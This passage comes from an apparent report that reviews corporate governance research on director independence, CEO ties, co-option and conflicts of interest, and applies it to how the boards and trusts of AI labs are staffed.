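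Bargaining power could also explain part of what looks like favouritism between friends. *What are friends for?* (Brown, Gao and colleagues, 2009) counted everyone a chief executive was likely to know through jobs, education, clubs and charities, rather than ties to directors specifically. Across more than 1,000 American companies in 2005, chief executives with more contacts earned more, and their pay depended less on performance. The paper suggests that well-connected people can find another job easily, so their threats to leave are credible. Because they are also likelier to know some of the directors already, part of the apparent favouritism may be the market price of a well-connected manager. However, the effect was weaker at companies where shareholders had strong rights, and a pure market price should not depend on those rights.

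Former colleagues may also be reluctant to dismiss each other. *The Role of Networks in the CEO and Director Labor Market* (Liu, 2010) found that chief executives were more likely to keep their jobs when more of the outside directors had professional ties to them. This finding alone could reflect either loyalty or good judgement, since directors who have worked with a chief executive may know that one bad year was bad luck.

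Formal independence still has value. Bonnie Buchanan, Shuhui Wang and Tina Yang studied how quickly boards correct the level of a chief executive's inside debt, which is the pension and deferred pay the company owes that executive. Too much inside debt can make a chief executive overly cautious, and too little can make one overly bold. According to AlphaGalileo's *Firms with independent board members are more willing to challenge risky CEO* (2026), board independence mattered more for these corrections than pressure from institutional investors or major shareholders. The researchers used the conventional definition of independence, so the directors classed as independent could include friends of the chief executive.

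### Audits and fraud

Audit committees face the strictest independence test, so if friendship with the chief executive still affects their monitoring, formal independence has not removed the problem. Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014) tested this in *The audit committee*, using American listed companies between 2004 and 2008, after the rules had become stricter.

Bruynseels and Cardinaels studied about 2,000 companies, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Study Says Many CEOs are Too Friendly with Audit Committees* (2014). At almost 40% of the companies, the audit committee had members with social ties to the chief executive, and on those committees nearly half of the members had such ties. The researchers sorted the ties into employment, education and friendship. They counted a member and the chief executive as friends if both belonged to the same club, leisure group or charity, such as the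 Augusta National Golf Club or the corporation behind Carnegie Hall.

Employment and education ties had no significant effect on financial reporting, but friendship ties did. Companies whose audit committees had friendship ties to the chief executive made more use of discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates rather than cash received. They also bought less auditing. Their auditors were less likely to warn that the company might fail or to report weaknesses in its internal controls. When auditors did report a weakness, they tended to do so late.

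Simple accounts could explain the lower audit fees, and good financial health could explain the lack of warnings about survival, but neither would explain why the same companies also stretched their profit estimates. Treating membership of the same club as friendship is more doubtful, because two members of a large charity may barely recognise each other.

For *Audit Committee Oversight of Fraud Risk*, Wilbanks, Hermanson and Sharma surveyed 134 audit committee members at American public companies about their personal and professional ties and about what their committees did to prevent fraudulent reporting. Members with personal ties to the chief executive reported that their committees did less. Survey respondents may overstate their diligence, but there is no obvious reason why friends of the chief executive would overstate it less than other members.

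*CEO Connectedness and Firm Transparency* (2024) reports that firms were less transparent to outsiders when their chief executives had more ties to the audit committee. This held after the researchers allowed for the chief executive's power and ability, and for boards appointed largely during the chief executive's tenure.

Investors seem to trust an audit committee less when its members are close to the chief executive. CPA Practice Advisor describes an experiment in which 263 non-professional investors considered companies that differed in the audit committee's ties. They liked a company least when two committee members had been at graduate school with the chief executive and had kept in touch for the 15 years since. *The effects of audit committee ties and industry expertise on investor judgments* found that, for investors, a committee member's industry expertise made up for a tie based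 on professional advice but not for a close friendship. These experiments measure trust in the committee, which a company may care about for its own sake, but not whether the committee does its job.

Research on fraud shows the sharpest contrast between colleagues and friends. *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud* (N.K. Chidambaran, Simi Kedia and Nagpurnanand Prabhala, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) describes a study of American enforcement actions for financial fraud between 2000 and 2006. Fraud was more likely where directors and the chief executive shared an education or other non-business background, and less likely where they had worked together, mainly if both had been executives. This may be because a former fellow executive knows how the chief executive operates and notices when the figures look odd.

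Enforcement actions include only frauds that were caught, so if friendly directors help hide a fraud, their company will look honest in the data. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, therefore considered the likelihood of committing fraud separately from the likelihood of being caught. They measured a different kind of connection, the share of top executives and directors appointed during the chief executive's tenure. Where this share was higher, fraud was more common and less likely to be detected, and the chief executive was less likely to lose the job once it came out.

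Ordinary network ties, through past jobs, education and social organisations, had much less effect in the researchers' data than appointment by the chief executive. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, their 2014 summary, reports confirming some of Chidambaran and colleagues' findings, but network ties were mostly unrelated to whether anyone detected the fraud, whether the chief executive kept the job afterwards or how many people the authorities charged. A director may feel more indebted to the person who offered the seat than to someone from the same university. Of the usual safeguards, only an independent audit committee seemed to reduce the danger from a chief executive's appointees.

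A shared working past can also be a cause for concern. Houston, Lee and Shan (2016) studied "gray" directors, outsiders whose links to the company keep them from counting as independent. Fraud was more common where former employees of the company served in this role, and more common still where the board had classified a former employee as fully independent, as exchange rules allow after three years. The association with fraud was weaker for bankers and consultants, whose ties to the company were commercial. A former colleague of the chief executive may be more useful as a monitor if the two worked together elsewhere and the colleague had no part in building the business under review.

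### Whether the ties are the cause

Almost all the evidence so far is correlational, so ties to the chief executive may not cause poor performance. A chief executive whose company is doing badly may look for allies on the board, and strangers may not want to join a failing company. Or a powerful chief executive may both choose friendly directors and make poor decisions, with the directors having little influence on either. Fracassi and Tate found some support for the idea that powerful chief executives choose friendly directors. Companies whose rules gave managers more protection from shareholders appointed directors with more ties to the chief executive.

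Fracassi and Tate report that in 2007, just before the financial crisis, 38.6% of the independent directors at banks that later joined the American government's rescue programme had ties to the chief executive, against 13.6% across the industry. They call this evidence "merely suggestive". Reckless banks may have had friendly boards, but the correlation could also reflect company size, because boards with more ties belonged to much larger companies on average and size alone could affect which banks took part in the rescue.

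To get closer to cause and effect, Fracassi and Tate looked at independent directors who died or who retired at or beyond the company's mandatory retirement age, since neither event is normally a response to the company's results. The sample contained 101 deaths and 866 retirements, and in 151 of these 967 cases the director had a tie to the chief executive. Losing any experienced director might affect a company, so they compared what happened after tied directors left with what happened after untied directors left.

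They measured company value with Tobin's Q, which divides the market value of a company's assets by their value in its accounts. A Q of 1.5 means investors will pay $1.50 for every dollar of assets on the books. Q rose about 7% more after a tied director left than after an untied one did. If ties made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance 5% to 10% of the time, which is weaker evidence than most researchers like. The evidence was slightly stronger when they began the comparison one year before the departure instead of two.

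The gain was largest, at about 10%, in companies where shareholders had weak rights, meaning that company rules or state law made it hard to remove managers or take the company over. Where shareholders had strong rights, Fracassi and Tate could not distinguish the gain from zero. However, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it is only a reasonable guess that friendly directors do less harm when somebody else can step in.

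Retirements are the weak point of the method. Some directors stay on past the official retirement age, and a company might keep a well-connected one while it is doing badly and let them retire once it recovers. Its value would then rise after the retirement, but not because of it. Deaths are much less open to this objection, but only 17 of the directors who died had ties to the chief executive. The gain measured from deaths alone was nearly as large, about 6%, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

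Fracassi and Tate found further support in acquisitions, which chief executives often propose and boards have to approve. Bad acquisitions are expensive. Using the deaths and retirements again, they estimated that a typical increase in the share of tied directors raised the yearly chance of an acquisition from 26% to about 42%, though this result too was only marginally significant.

Over the three days around the announcement of a large bid, the buyer's shares fell by 0.8% if its board had many ties to the chief executive, and barely moved if it had few. The average bid by a company with many ties cost its shareholders $473 million, $354 million more than the average for other bidders. Fracassi and Tate estimate the total cost of a typical increase in tied directors at $499 million for a mid-sized company, so failing to stop a single bad deal could account for the whole loss.

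Fracassi and Tate allow that some directors may have seen the problem and kept quiet for fear of losing a friend or a future job. Others may have trusted the chief executive and seen the business the same way, and so not looked hard enough for reasons to say no. A declaration of interests might identify the first kind of director but would do little about the second, who believes the deal is good.

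Fracassi and Tate found that companies whose boards have more ties to the chief executive make more acquisitions. Lee (2012), in *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value*, found instead that such ties made acquisitions less frequent in a large sample of American companies from 2000 to 2010. The two studies cover largely the same years, so they probably disagree because they measured ties or chose companies differently. The effect of ties on the number of deals is best treated as unsettled until someone reconciles the results.

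Changes in the law are another possible test. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the exchange rules that followed in 2003 forced many boards to become more independent, regardless of how their companies were performing. Researchers can therefore compare companies that had to change with companies that already complied. This works reasonably well for formal independence, because the share of independent directors rose sharply from 2002 to 2005 and the two groups converged.

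The reforms are of little use for studying the effects of social ties, because they did not cause a sudden drop in those ties. Fracassi and Tate found that the share of independent directors with ties to the chief executive stayed roughly constant through the reforms, as did the rate at which boards added such directors. Companies met the new rules without making their boards any less connected to their chief executives.

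The reforms may still have weakened the link between friendship and fraud. Chidambaran and colleagues found that non-professional ties were no longer a statistically significant predictor of fraud after 2002, while shared work experience still protected against it. But their data end in 2006, when some recent frauds may not yet have come to light, and the effect may have disappeared only because so short a period had too few cases. The reforms did not make friendship harmless, since Bruynseels and Cardinaels found that it was still associated with weaker audits in data that run to 2008.

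Khanna and colleagues tried to test whether having more of the chief executive's appointees in place makes fraud more likely. They used deaths of chief executives, other executives and directors, and the remoteness of a company's headquarters, because these should change the number of appointees without directly affecting the temptation to commit fraud. The link between appointees and fraud held up. A remote headquarters may affect fraud in other ways, for instance because fewer journalists and analysts visit, but that objection does not apply to the deaths.

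A fairly demanding test supports the claim that a chief executive's own appointees increase the risk of fraud, and a weaker test supports the claim that social ties lower company value. Hwang and Kim's findings on pay and dismissal don't draw on a similar accident of timing, so they remain correlations from about 100 very large companies. They are consistent with favouritism, and the poor performance that followed the extra pay supports that interpretation. The audit findings, taken alone, would also be only correlations.

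Experiments offer some independent evidence that friendship with the chief executive harms monitoring. The researcher decides which directors are friends with the chief executive, so the results can't be explained by weak chief executives picking friendly directors. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, studied directors' decisions on research spending and the chief executive's bonus. They concluded that friendship with the chief executive can impair a director's objectivity. However, an experiment can't reproduce a 20-year friendship or the pressure of a real boardroom.

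The same experiment raises doubts about requiring companies to publish the social ties between managers and directors. In CPA Practice Advisor, Bruynseels urges regulators to consider such a rule, since the data she and Cardinaels used cost thousands of dollars. When Rose and colleagues had the friendship disclosed, directors cut research spending further and gave the chief executive a larger bonus than when it stayed private. In a second experiment, shareholders were more willing to accept the research cuts if they knew about the friendship.

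## Shared board seats and ties to investors and business partners

Researchers can study shared board seats, investments and contracts more precisely than friendships, and shareholders find them easier to prove in court.

Shared board seats can weaken oversight even if no money changes hands. Two chief executives who sit on each other's boards each have a reason to go easy on the other. A director who also works for an investor or a supplier may have to choose between the interests of two organisations. Directors also carry habits, including bad ones, from one board to the next.

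### Executives on each other's boards

Hallock (1997), in *Reciprocally Interlocking Boards of Directors and Executive Compensation*, recorded who sat on the boards of America's largest companies in 1992, a total of 9,804 seats held by 7,519 people. About 8% of chief executives sat on the board of another company whose own chief executive sat on theirs. About 20% of companies had a looser link, in which a current or retired employee of each company sat on the other's board. Hallock shuffled the directors among the seats at random 999 times to see how many links would arise by coincidence, and found that the real number was five times higher.

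Hallock found that chief executives who sat on each other's boards earned 46% to 52% more than other chief executives, depending on the measure of pay. Most of this gap arose because their companies were more than twice as large by market value, and large companies pay more. After Hallock controlled for company size, industry and the chief executive's age and experience, the gap in salary and bonus shrank to about 7%, which could easily be due to chance.

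Some companies share directors because they do business together, and Hallock found a documented business relationship at 36% of the companies whose chief executives sat on each other's boards. When he stopped counting these companies as interlocked, the pay gap rose to 17%, but a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in eight. Where any employees of two companies, not just the chief executives, sat on each other's boards, the chief executive's salary, bonus and extras together were about 15% higher, a statistically significant difference. The difference was much larger for the extras alone, such as insurance policies and club memberships, perhaps because generosity there is less visible.

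Godechot, Horton and Millo's *Executive Pay* followed the same executives over time at 3,395 American companies between 1990 and 2015, because interlocked companies might employ people who would earn more anywhere. Before 2004, executives whose companies began sharing board seats in both directions saw their bonuses rise by about 22% more than changes in the companies' size and results would explain. The extra pay disappeared after the stock exchanges brought in their rule against executives setting each other's pay. Executives with these ties then earned less than others, perhaps because their boards were overcorrecting for a conflict that had become obvious.

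The rule did not cover longer loops, in which an executive of company A sits on B's board, one from B sits on C's and one from C sits on A's. Godechot and colleagues found that these loops were still associated with higher bonuses after 2004, although only 59 companies were ever in one. They also found little sign that either arrangement improved a company's results over the next two years, which makes it less likely that the executives had earned the bonuses by building useful alliances.

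Direct exchanges of seats involved at most 2.7% of the companies in any year and had almost disappeared by the end of the period studied, so an AI lab is unlikely to have one. The more useful lesson for the labs is that a rule against one kind of tie can work, but only against that kind.

### How practices spread from board to board

The best evidence that directors carry bad practices from one board to another comes from a scandal over backdated stock options. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose the shares cost $20 in March and $30 in June. A company that grants an option in June but dates it March gives the executive an immediate gain of $10 a share, while its accounts show an option with no built-in gain. Many American companies secretly backdated options in this way.

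Companies did not disclose that they were backdating stock options, so Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby doubted that each had come up with the idea independently. In *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks* (2009), they found that a company was more likely to start backdating if one of its directors also sat on the board of a company that had already done it. The increase was about a third of the overall rate, so if 12% of all companies backdated, a shared director would add about four percentage points.

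Bizjak and colleagues linked the spread of backdating to shared auditors and location as well as shared directors. *How Do Accounting Practices Spread* reports that the odds of backdating were 53% to 88% higher at companies whose law firm had another client that did it, even after allowing for shared directors. Some of the apparent effect of directors may therefore come from unmeasured ties to advisers and neighbouring companies. Companies were also more likely to start backdating when their directors were receiving options themselves.

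Bizjak and colleagues found little evidence that board independence, or separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive, affected backdating. That makes sense if directors had come to see backdating as normal, since a director with no ties to the chief executive can still believe that everybody does it.

Ideas about fair pay seem to spread between companies in a similar way. Kim and Song (2016), in *CEO Compensation and Concurrent Executive Employment of Outside Directors*, matched American companies with the companies where their outside directors were, or had been, executives. When chief executives' pay at the directors' own companies rose by $1.00, the chief executive's pay at the company they oversaw rose by about $0.22. Leaving out the companies that had exchanged directors made little difference, so mutual favours can't be the main reason. Kim and Song suggest that directors may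 use the pay they know best as a reference point. But their data cover only 2002 and 2003, so the estimate depends on changes over a single year.

A director who sits on the boards of several technology companies could bring an AI lab a strict process for reviewing new products, or a belief that such reviews are a formality. An outsider can't tell which from the shared board seats alone.

### How investors fill a start-up's board

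Most frontier labs began as start-ups, whose boards differ greatly from those of large listed companies. Investors usually negotiate board seats when they invest, so a start-up adds more investor directors as it raises more money.

*Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) traced this process at 7,780 American start-ups between 2002 and 2017. The average board had between four and five members. About two came from venture capital firms, slightly fewer were founders or other executives, and often one was independent of both groups. After the first round of funding, founders and executives most often had control. After the second, the typical board had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who could break a tie. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of the boards.

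Independent directors have a different job at a start-up than at a large listed company, because a start-up's investors already sit on the board and can watch the managers themselves. Ewens and Malenko argue that the independent director's main role early on is to mediate between investors and managers, so that neither side can exploit the other. Start-ups were more likely to have an independent director with a deciding vote when one of their investors had a record of replacing chief executives, and less likely when the investors had backed the same founder before. Independent directors who joined early were less likely to have past connections to either side. The role later became more advisory, and many of those who joined shortly before a stock market listing had run companies or served on listed boards.

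A single independent director can mediate and break ties when founders and investors disagree, but can easily be outvoted if both want to release a model early. Founders and investors may agree in this way on safety questions, because neither group represents the people who would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model.

Founders have also gained power relative to investors. Among start-ups that first raised money in 2003, investors controlled about 60% of boards after the second funding round, compared with about 25% among those that first raised money in 2013. Ewens and Malenko link the change to a growing supply of venture capital, which lets founders bargain harder. Investors have competed fiercely to fund the leading AI labs, so their founders have probably been in an unusually good position to keep control.

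### Divided loyalty in the Trados case

A venture capitalist on a start-up's board has duties to both the start-up and the fund that invested in it. These duties can conflict because venture investors usually hold preferred stock, which gives them a fixed sum from a sale before founders and employees with common stock get anything.

In *In re Trados Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), Judge Travis Laster used an example from two law professors to explain the conflict between investors and common shareholders over selling a company. In the example, investors are entitled to the first $50 million from any sale. The company has an even chance of being worth $90 million or nothing in a year, so a buyer offers the average, $45 million, today. If the board accepts, the investors take all of it. If the board waits, the investors can expect an average of $25 million and the common shareholders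 $20 million. The expected total is the same either way, but the investors do better if the board sells now, while the common shareholders do better if it waits.

Trados made translation software. It was growing, but too slowly for its venture investors, who began looking for a buyer in 2004. The board approved a plan that gave managers a share of any sale price ahead of everyone else, and in 2005 Trados was sold to a competitor for $60 million. The managers received $7.8 million, the preferred shareholders $52.2 million and the common shareholders nothing. A common shareholder sued the directors. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair*, Berger (2013), a lawyer whose firm represented the directors, described the basic facts as common.

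Laster found that the three directors who represented venture firms were not independent. Joseph Prang's ties were less direct, since he was neither a Trados manager nor a partner in a venture firm. He had been president of a company backed by Sequoia, a leading venture firm, which then asked him to work with other companies it had invested in. He had put about $300,000 into Sequoia's funds. He was also chief executive of another Sequoia-backed company, where the Sequoia partner on the Trados board was a director too. Sequoia had chosen Prang for the Trados board.

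Laster concluded that this history had left Prang with a sense of "owingness" that compromised his independence. Prang also stood to receive $220,633 from the sale, nearly twice his annual salary. Laster cited scholars who argue that outside directors of start-ups often side with venture capitalists, who can recommend them for more board seats, but held that the shareholder had to prove this about Prang in particular. He added that he could well have decided differently if Prang had been more candid about his ties.

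The directors still won. Laster found that they had treated the common shareholders unfairly in arranging the sale, but that these shareholders had lost nothing because their stock was already worthless.

Investors' right to be paid first matters much less at a lab whose value has risen far above what they paid. But venture funds still have to return money to their own investors within a limited time, so a year's delay for safety testing may hurt a fund more than it hurts a founder who plans to stay for decades.

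### Business deals and gifts to charity

Money can also reach a director through an organisation that the director runs. The stock exchanges' limits on such dealings grow with the size of that organisation, so an AI lab's director who works for a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue could pass the NYSE's bright-line test even if the lab paid that company $2 billion a year. The NYSE limit also doesn't apply to a director who only owns shares in the supplier. This matters at labs such as OpenAI, where some directors have companies and investments of their own.

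There can be good reasons for such ties. According to NYU Stern, some researchers think companies share directors to improve their contracts with each other, or to reduce uncertainty when one depends on the other's resources. A lab that needs enormous amounts of computing power might well want a director who understands its supplier.

Company gifts to a director's charity get less attention. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* (Cai, Xu and Yang, 2016) studied S&P 500 companies from 2003 to 2012. When a company gave to charities connected with an independent director, the gifts averaged about $500,000 per director, while a director's pay was about $200,000 a year. The NYSE's limit on business payments does not apply to donations, so a gift of any size leaves the director formally independent.

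After allowing for the usual influences on pay, companies that gave to charities linked to their directors paid their chief executives about $874,000 (9.2%) more than other companies did. Gifts to charities with no link to a director had no such effect. The extra pay appeared only where the charities were linked to members of the pay committee, and mainly where the links involved the committee's chair or several members.

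Chief executives' pay also changed with the timing of the donations, rising by $1.2 million more than usual when a company began giving to its directors' charities and by $1.2 million less than usual when it stopped. Companies tended to start giving to a director's charities the year after the director joined the board and to stop the year after the director retired. Cai and colleagues also found that when directors sat on two boards and only one of the companies gave to their charities, that company paid its chief executive more. This makes it harder to argue that certain directors are generous to everyone.

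The gifts were also associated with other signs of weaker monitoring. Companies that gave to the charities of three or more independent directors were less likely to dismiss their chief executive for a poor share price. Financial reporting was worse when the gifts went to the charities of the audit committee's chair or several of its members. This doesn't prove that the gifts weakened monitoring, since badly run companies were also more likely to make them, but the pattern across committees is hard to explain otherwise.

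These results matter for AI oversight because nonprofit leaders are natural candidates for it. They have experience serving a public purpose and usually own no shares in the lab. Several of Anthropic's first trustees, including Paul Christiano, led nonprofits. But raising money is a large part of a nonprofit leader's job, and AI companies, their founders and their early employees are now among the donors with the most to give. A rule that trustees may not hold shares does not cover donations to a trustee's organisation. A rule limited to company donations would miss a gift from a founder's own fortune, which would not appear in the company's accounts.

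### Competitors, cloud partners and antitrust law

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law from 1914, bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time. Boardroom Alpha's *FAQ* explains the concern that a shared director could help competitors collude. The government does not have to show that collusion took place. The usual remedy is for the director to leave one of the boards. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, was examining the overlap between the companies.

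The ban has large exceptions. It does not apply if competing products make up less than 2% of either company's total sales. A technology company with $250 billion in sales could sell almost $5 billion of competing AI products and still share a director with a lab. The ban also does not cover investors, suppliers and customers that do not compete with the company. Because the ban is meant to protect competition, a director can comply with it and still be a poor check on management.

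Section 8 names directors and officers but not board observers, who attend meetings and read board papers but cannot vote. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, obtained an observer seat after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made good progress and that the role was no longer necessary. Antitrust authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain were examining the partnership at the time, which may have influenced Microsoft's decision.

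Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft included a claim under Section 8. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement in the case. They took no position on the facts, but argued that ending an interlock does not automatically end a claim about it.

The same month, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained significant rights to equity and a share of revenue, along with some consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. Some partners also had access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers, but did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

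Rights like these come from contracts, so they don't depend on having someone on the board. Microsoft could leave OpenAI's boardroom without giving up its investment or its cloud agreement. A director with no personal tie to a cloud company still has to consider what that company might do if the lab delayed a product that both companies expected to sell.

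## How overseers are chosen, kept and punished

A director with no shares, contracts or friends at a company still owes the seat to whoever chose them, and that person may be able to deny them another term. Blue Bell's director W.J. Rankin was an extreme case because he owed his whole career to one family. Most directors owe far less, but people who choose their own overseers still have a reason to avoid candidates who might cause them trouble.

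### Who suggests the candidate

At a listed American company, a nominating committee of the board usually proposes a list of new directors and shareholders vote on it. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, note that shareholders almost always approve the list, so directors are in effect chosen at the nomination stage.

In the 1990s many chief executives openly took part in choosing new directors. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) studied 766 outside directors appointed at Fortune 500 companies. It counted a chief executive as involved if he or she sat on the nominating committee or if the company had no such committee. Companies with involved chief executives appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" outsiders, who had conflicts of interest, than companies that kept the chief executive out. When they did appoint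 an independent director, their share prices reacted less favourably, which suggests that investors had less trust in that director's independence.

The stock exchanges now reserve nominating committees for independent directors, except at controlled companies, but a chief executive can still suggest a name to the committee. Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) examined the filings for 20,746 directors appointed from 2010 onwards and found this disclosure for only about 26%. Where companies disclosed a source, search firms had recommended 44% of the directors, sitting independent directors 30%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%. The last figure is probably too low, because companies are reluctant to reveal that the chief executive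 picked an overseer.

Search firms reduce the role of personal contacts in choosing directors but don't remove it. About 42% of candidates recommended by independent directors had a direct connection to someone on the board, compared with 26% of those from search firms. But when a search firm's candidate did have such a connection, it was to the chief executive in 70% of cases.

Ferri and colleagues also found that directors recommended by the chief executive later attracted more opposition in shareholder votes than those recommended by independent directors. The same people had not attracted unusual opposition on other boards, so they may have behaved differently towards a chief executive who had brought them in. But shareholders could see in the filings who had recommended each director, and some may have voted against these directors only because the chief executive had recommended them.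 Despite the opposition, these directors were more likely than those found by search firms to chair the board or one of its committees three years after joining.

A board candidate's opinion of the company is usually private, but financial analysts publish theirs as recommendations to buy or sell its shares. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012), in *Hiring Cheerleaders*, studied analysts who joined the boards of companies they had covered. About 82% of these analysts' recommendations had been to buy, compared with 57% of other analysts'. The appointed analysts also had poorer records than their peers, and the companies that appointed them were more likely to have managers on the nominating committee. Analysts who admire a company may be more willing to join its board, which could explain the difference in recommendations but not the other two findings.

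### Boards filled under the current chief executive

Outsiders rarely know who suggested a director, but they can always find out when the director joined. Coles and colleagues therefore treat every director who arrived after the chief executive took office as co-opted, whether or not the director counts as independent. Their measure is a simple fraction:

Co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

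If six of a board's ten members joined under the current chief executive, co-option is 0.6. A second version of the measure weights directors by their years of service, since newcomers may have less influence. If those six have served two years each and the other four 12 years each, the co-opted directors account for 12 of the board's 60 years of service, so weighted co-option is 0.2.

On the average S&P 1500 board between 1996 and 2010, independent directors held 69% of the seats, but directors appointed under the current chief executive held 47%. Independent directors appointed before the chief executive took office held only about a third of the seats.

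Boards with more co-opted directors were slower to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. When co-option rose from its average of 0.47 to 0.79, the link between poor share returns and dismissal weakened by almost two-thirds, and on a fully co-opted board it nearly disappeared. Because companies seldom admit to firing anyone, Coles and colleagues counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, so their count must include some who left by choice.

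The same rise in co-option was associated with about 7% more pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year. Pay followed performance no more closely than before, so the extra money was not a reward for accepting more risk. The overall share of independent directors, which companies advertise, explained little about either dismissals or pay. Independent directors who joined before the chief executive were associated with firmer monitoring on both counts, and those who joined later with weaker monitoring.

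Successful chief executives tend to stay longer, which automatically raises co-option, so Coles and colleagues also tested the part of co-option that length of service did not explain, and found similar results. They then used the stock exchange reforms that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as another test. Companies without a majority of independent directors mostly complied by adding new ones, who counted as co-opted because they joined under the sitting chief executive. This raised co-option for a reason unrelated to the companies' performance, and most of the earlier findings held. The reforms changed many other things at the same time, which weakens the test, but the results suggest that a rule meant to strengthen monitoring also gave some chief executives more directors who had joined under them.

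*The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports that co-opted boards, and especially their independent members, promote innovation, because managers who are less afraid of dismissal can take on projects that may fail. Both this study and the one by Coles and colleagues find that co-option weakens the link between performance and dismissal, but they differ on whether that harms companies. It seems harmful for safety oversight at an AI lab, since an overseer is there partly to make managers worry about the consequences of a reckless release.

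Where a lab's founder is still chief executive, every outside director joined later, so all of them count as co-opted. The co-opted fraction is therefore the same whether those directors are the founder's old friends or strangers whom investors insisted on. Khanna, Kim and Lu found that fraud was more common at companies whose boards were full of the chief executive's appointees, but that finding has the same limit when applied to founders.

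### What dissent costs a director

A nominating committee can remove a troublesome director without dismissing them. It can wait until the director's term ends, decline to renominate them, and present the departure as routine.

Directors can also punish one another socially. Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors in Line*, surveyed directors of large American companies. Those who had supported reforms that limited a chief executive's power, such as splitting the jobs of chairman and chief executive, reported more "social distancing" on the other boards where they sat. Colleagues left them out of informal meetings, asked for their views less often and did not take up their comments. Directors who had experienced this were less likely to support such reforms again.

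Members of other companies' boards punished these directors, who had done nothing to offend on those boards. Many of the members were chief executives themselves and had an interest in discouraging the reforms. A survey can't rule out that some of the directors were hard to get along with, but that would not easily explain why the coldness followed particular votes.

Westphal and Zajac argue that chief executives who serve as outside directors usually support a fellow chief executive by resisting tighter board control, but may push for it after their own boards have imposed it on them. Scrutiny can then replace deference as the norm and spread through the same network of directors.

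Evidence is mixed on how directors' conduct affects their later careers. Helland (2006) and Marshall (2011) found that acting in shareholders' interests hurt a director's chances of joining other boards. Zajac and Westphal (1996) found that a director's chances depended on who controlled the recruiting company. Boards with power over their chief executives tended to recruit directors with a record of challenging management, while companies dominated by managers preferred directors with a record of going along with management.

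Evidence from China is unusually direct because listed companies there must publish independent directors' dissenting votes. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, studied votes from 2004 to 2012 and found that directors with more of their careers ahead of them dissented more, and that dissenters eventually gained more board seats. Ma and Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that Chinese directors tended to dissent after the chairman who had appointed them had left, or within 60 days of the chairman's departure or their own. Dissent may help a director's career when the public can see it, but many directors still wait until they no longer need the chairman's goodwill.

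An overseer at an AI lab has fewer alternative positions than a director of an ordinary company. If an expert on AI risk offends one lab, its former staff may run the institutes, advise the funders and sit on the other oversight bodies that might offer a similar job. Nobody has measured whether these former staff hold grudges, but the possibility could make a reasonable overseer reluctant to offend the lab.

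### Boards that choose their own successors

The sitting members of a self-perpetuating board choose their own successors, so the chief executive and the shareholders have no formal role in the choice. Many charities and universities work this way, as do the OpenAI Foundation's board and Anthropic's trust, though with differences covered later.

The argument for letting overseers choose each other is that it protects them from shareholders, who can vote out ordinary directors for giving up too much profit. Overseers chosen this way can turn down a profitable product without risking their seats. They can also hold a company to its original purpose for decades, even as its shareholders and managers change.

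Some investors welcome the arrangement. *Neela Hummel on Anthropic* (How Is Incorruptible Going?, 2026) quotes Hummel, a financial planner, praising Anthropic for separating "economics and stewardship", with shareholders receiving the profits and a trust with a mission electing most of the board.

But when people choose their own successors, most start with people they know. Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, as cited by Ferri and colleagues, found that more than 80% of new independent directors at American companies already had a professional connection to the board, directly or through one other person. With a self-perpetuating board, no shareholder or other outsider has the power to propose someone from outside those networks.

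Suppose an AI lab's trust has five members. None holds shares, and all want the best person for the job. Four come from the same circle as the lab's founders, having worked at the same few companies, institutes and funders. The fifth is a retired judge. Each of the four knows 20 qualified candidates, 18 of whom belong to the circle. The judge also knows 20, but only two belong to it. Across the field, 20% of qualified people belong to the circle.

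Each year one member, chosen at random, leaves. All five members, including the one leaving, nominate a random person from their own contacts, and then they draw one of the five names at random. The chance that the new member belongs to the circle is (4 × 90% + 1 × 10%) ÷ 5, which is 74%.

| How the trust fills a seat | Chance that the first new member is from the circle | Average number from the circle after ten years |
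|---|---|---|
| A random draw from everyone qualified | 20% | 1.3 of 5 |
| A random draw from the members' five nominees | 74% | 3.5 of 5 |
| A majority vote, where members from the circle support one another's nominees | 90% | 4.4 of 5 |

After ten years, usually no more than one of the original members is left, but the circle still has a majority in both versions that rely on the members' contacts. Its share falls slowly when the winner is drawn from a hat, because the judge's nominee sometimes wins, and rises when the winner is chosen by vote, because the judge's nominee never wins.

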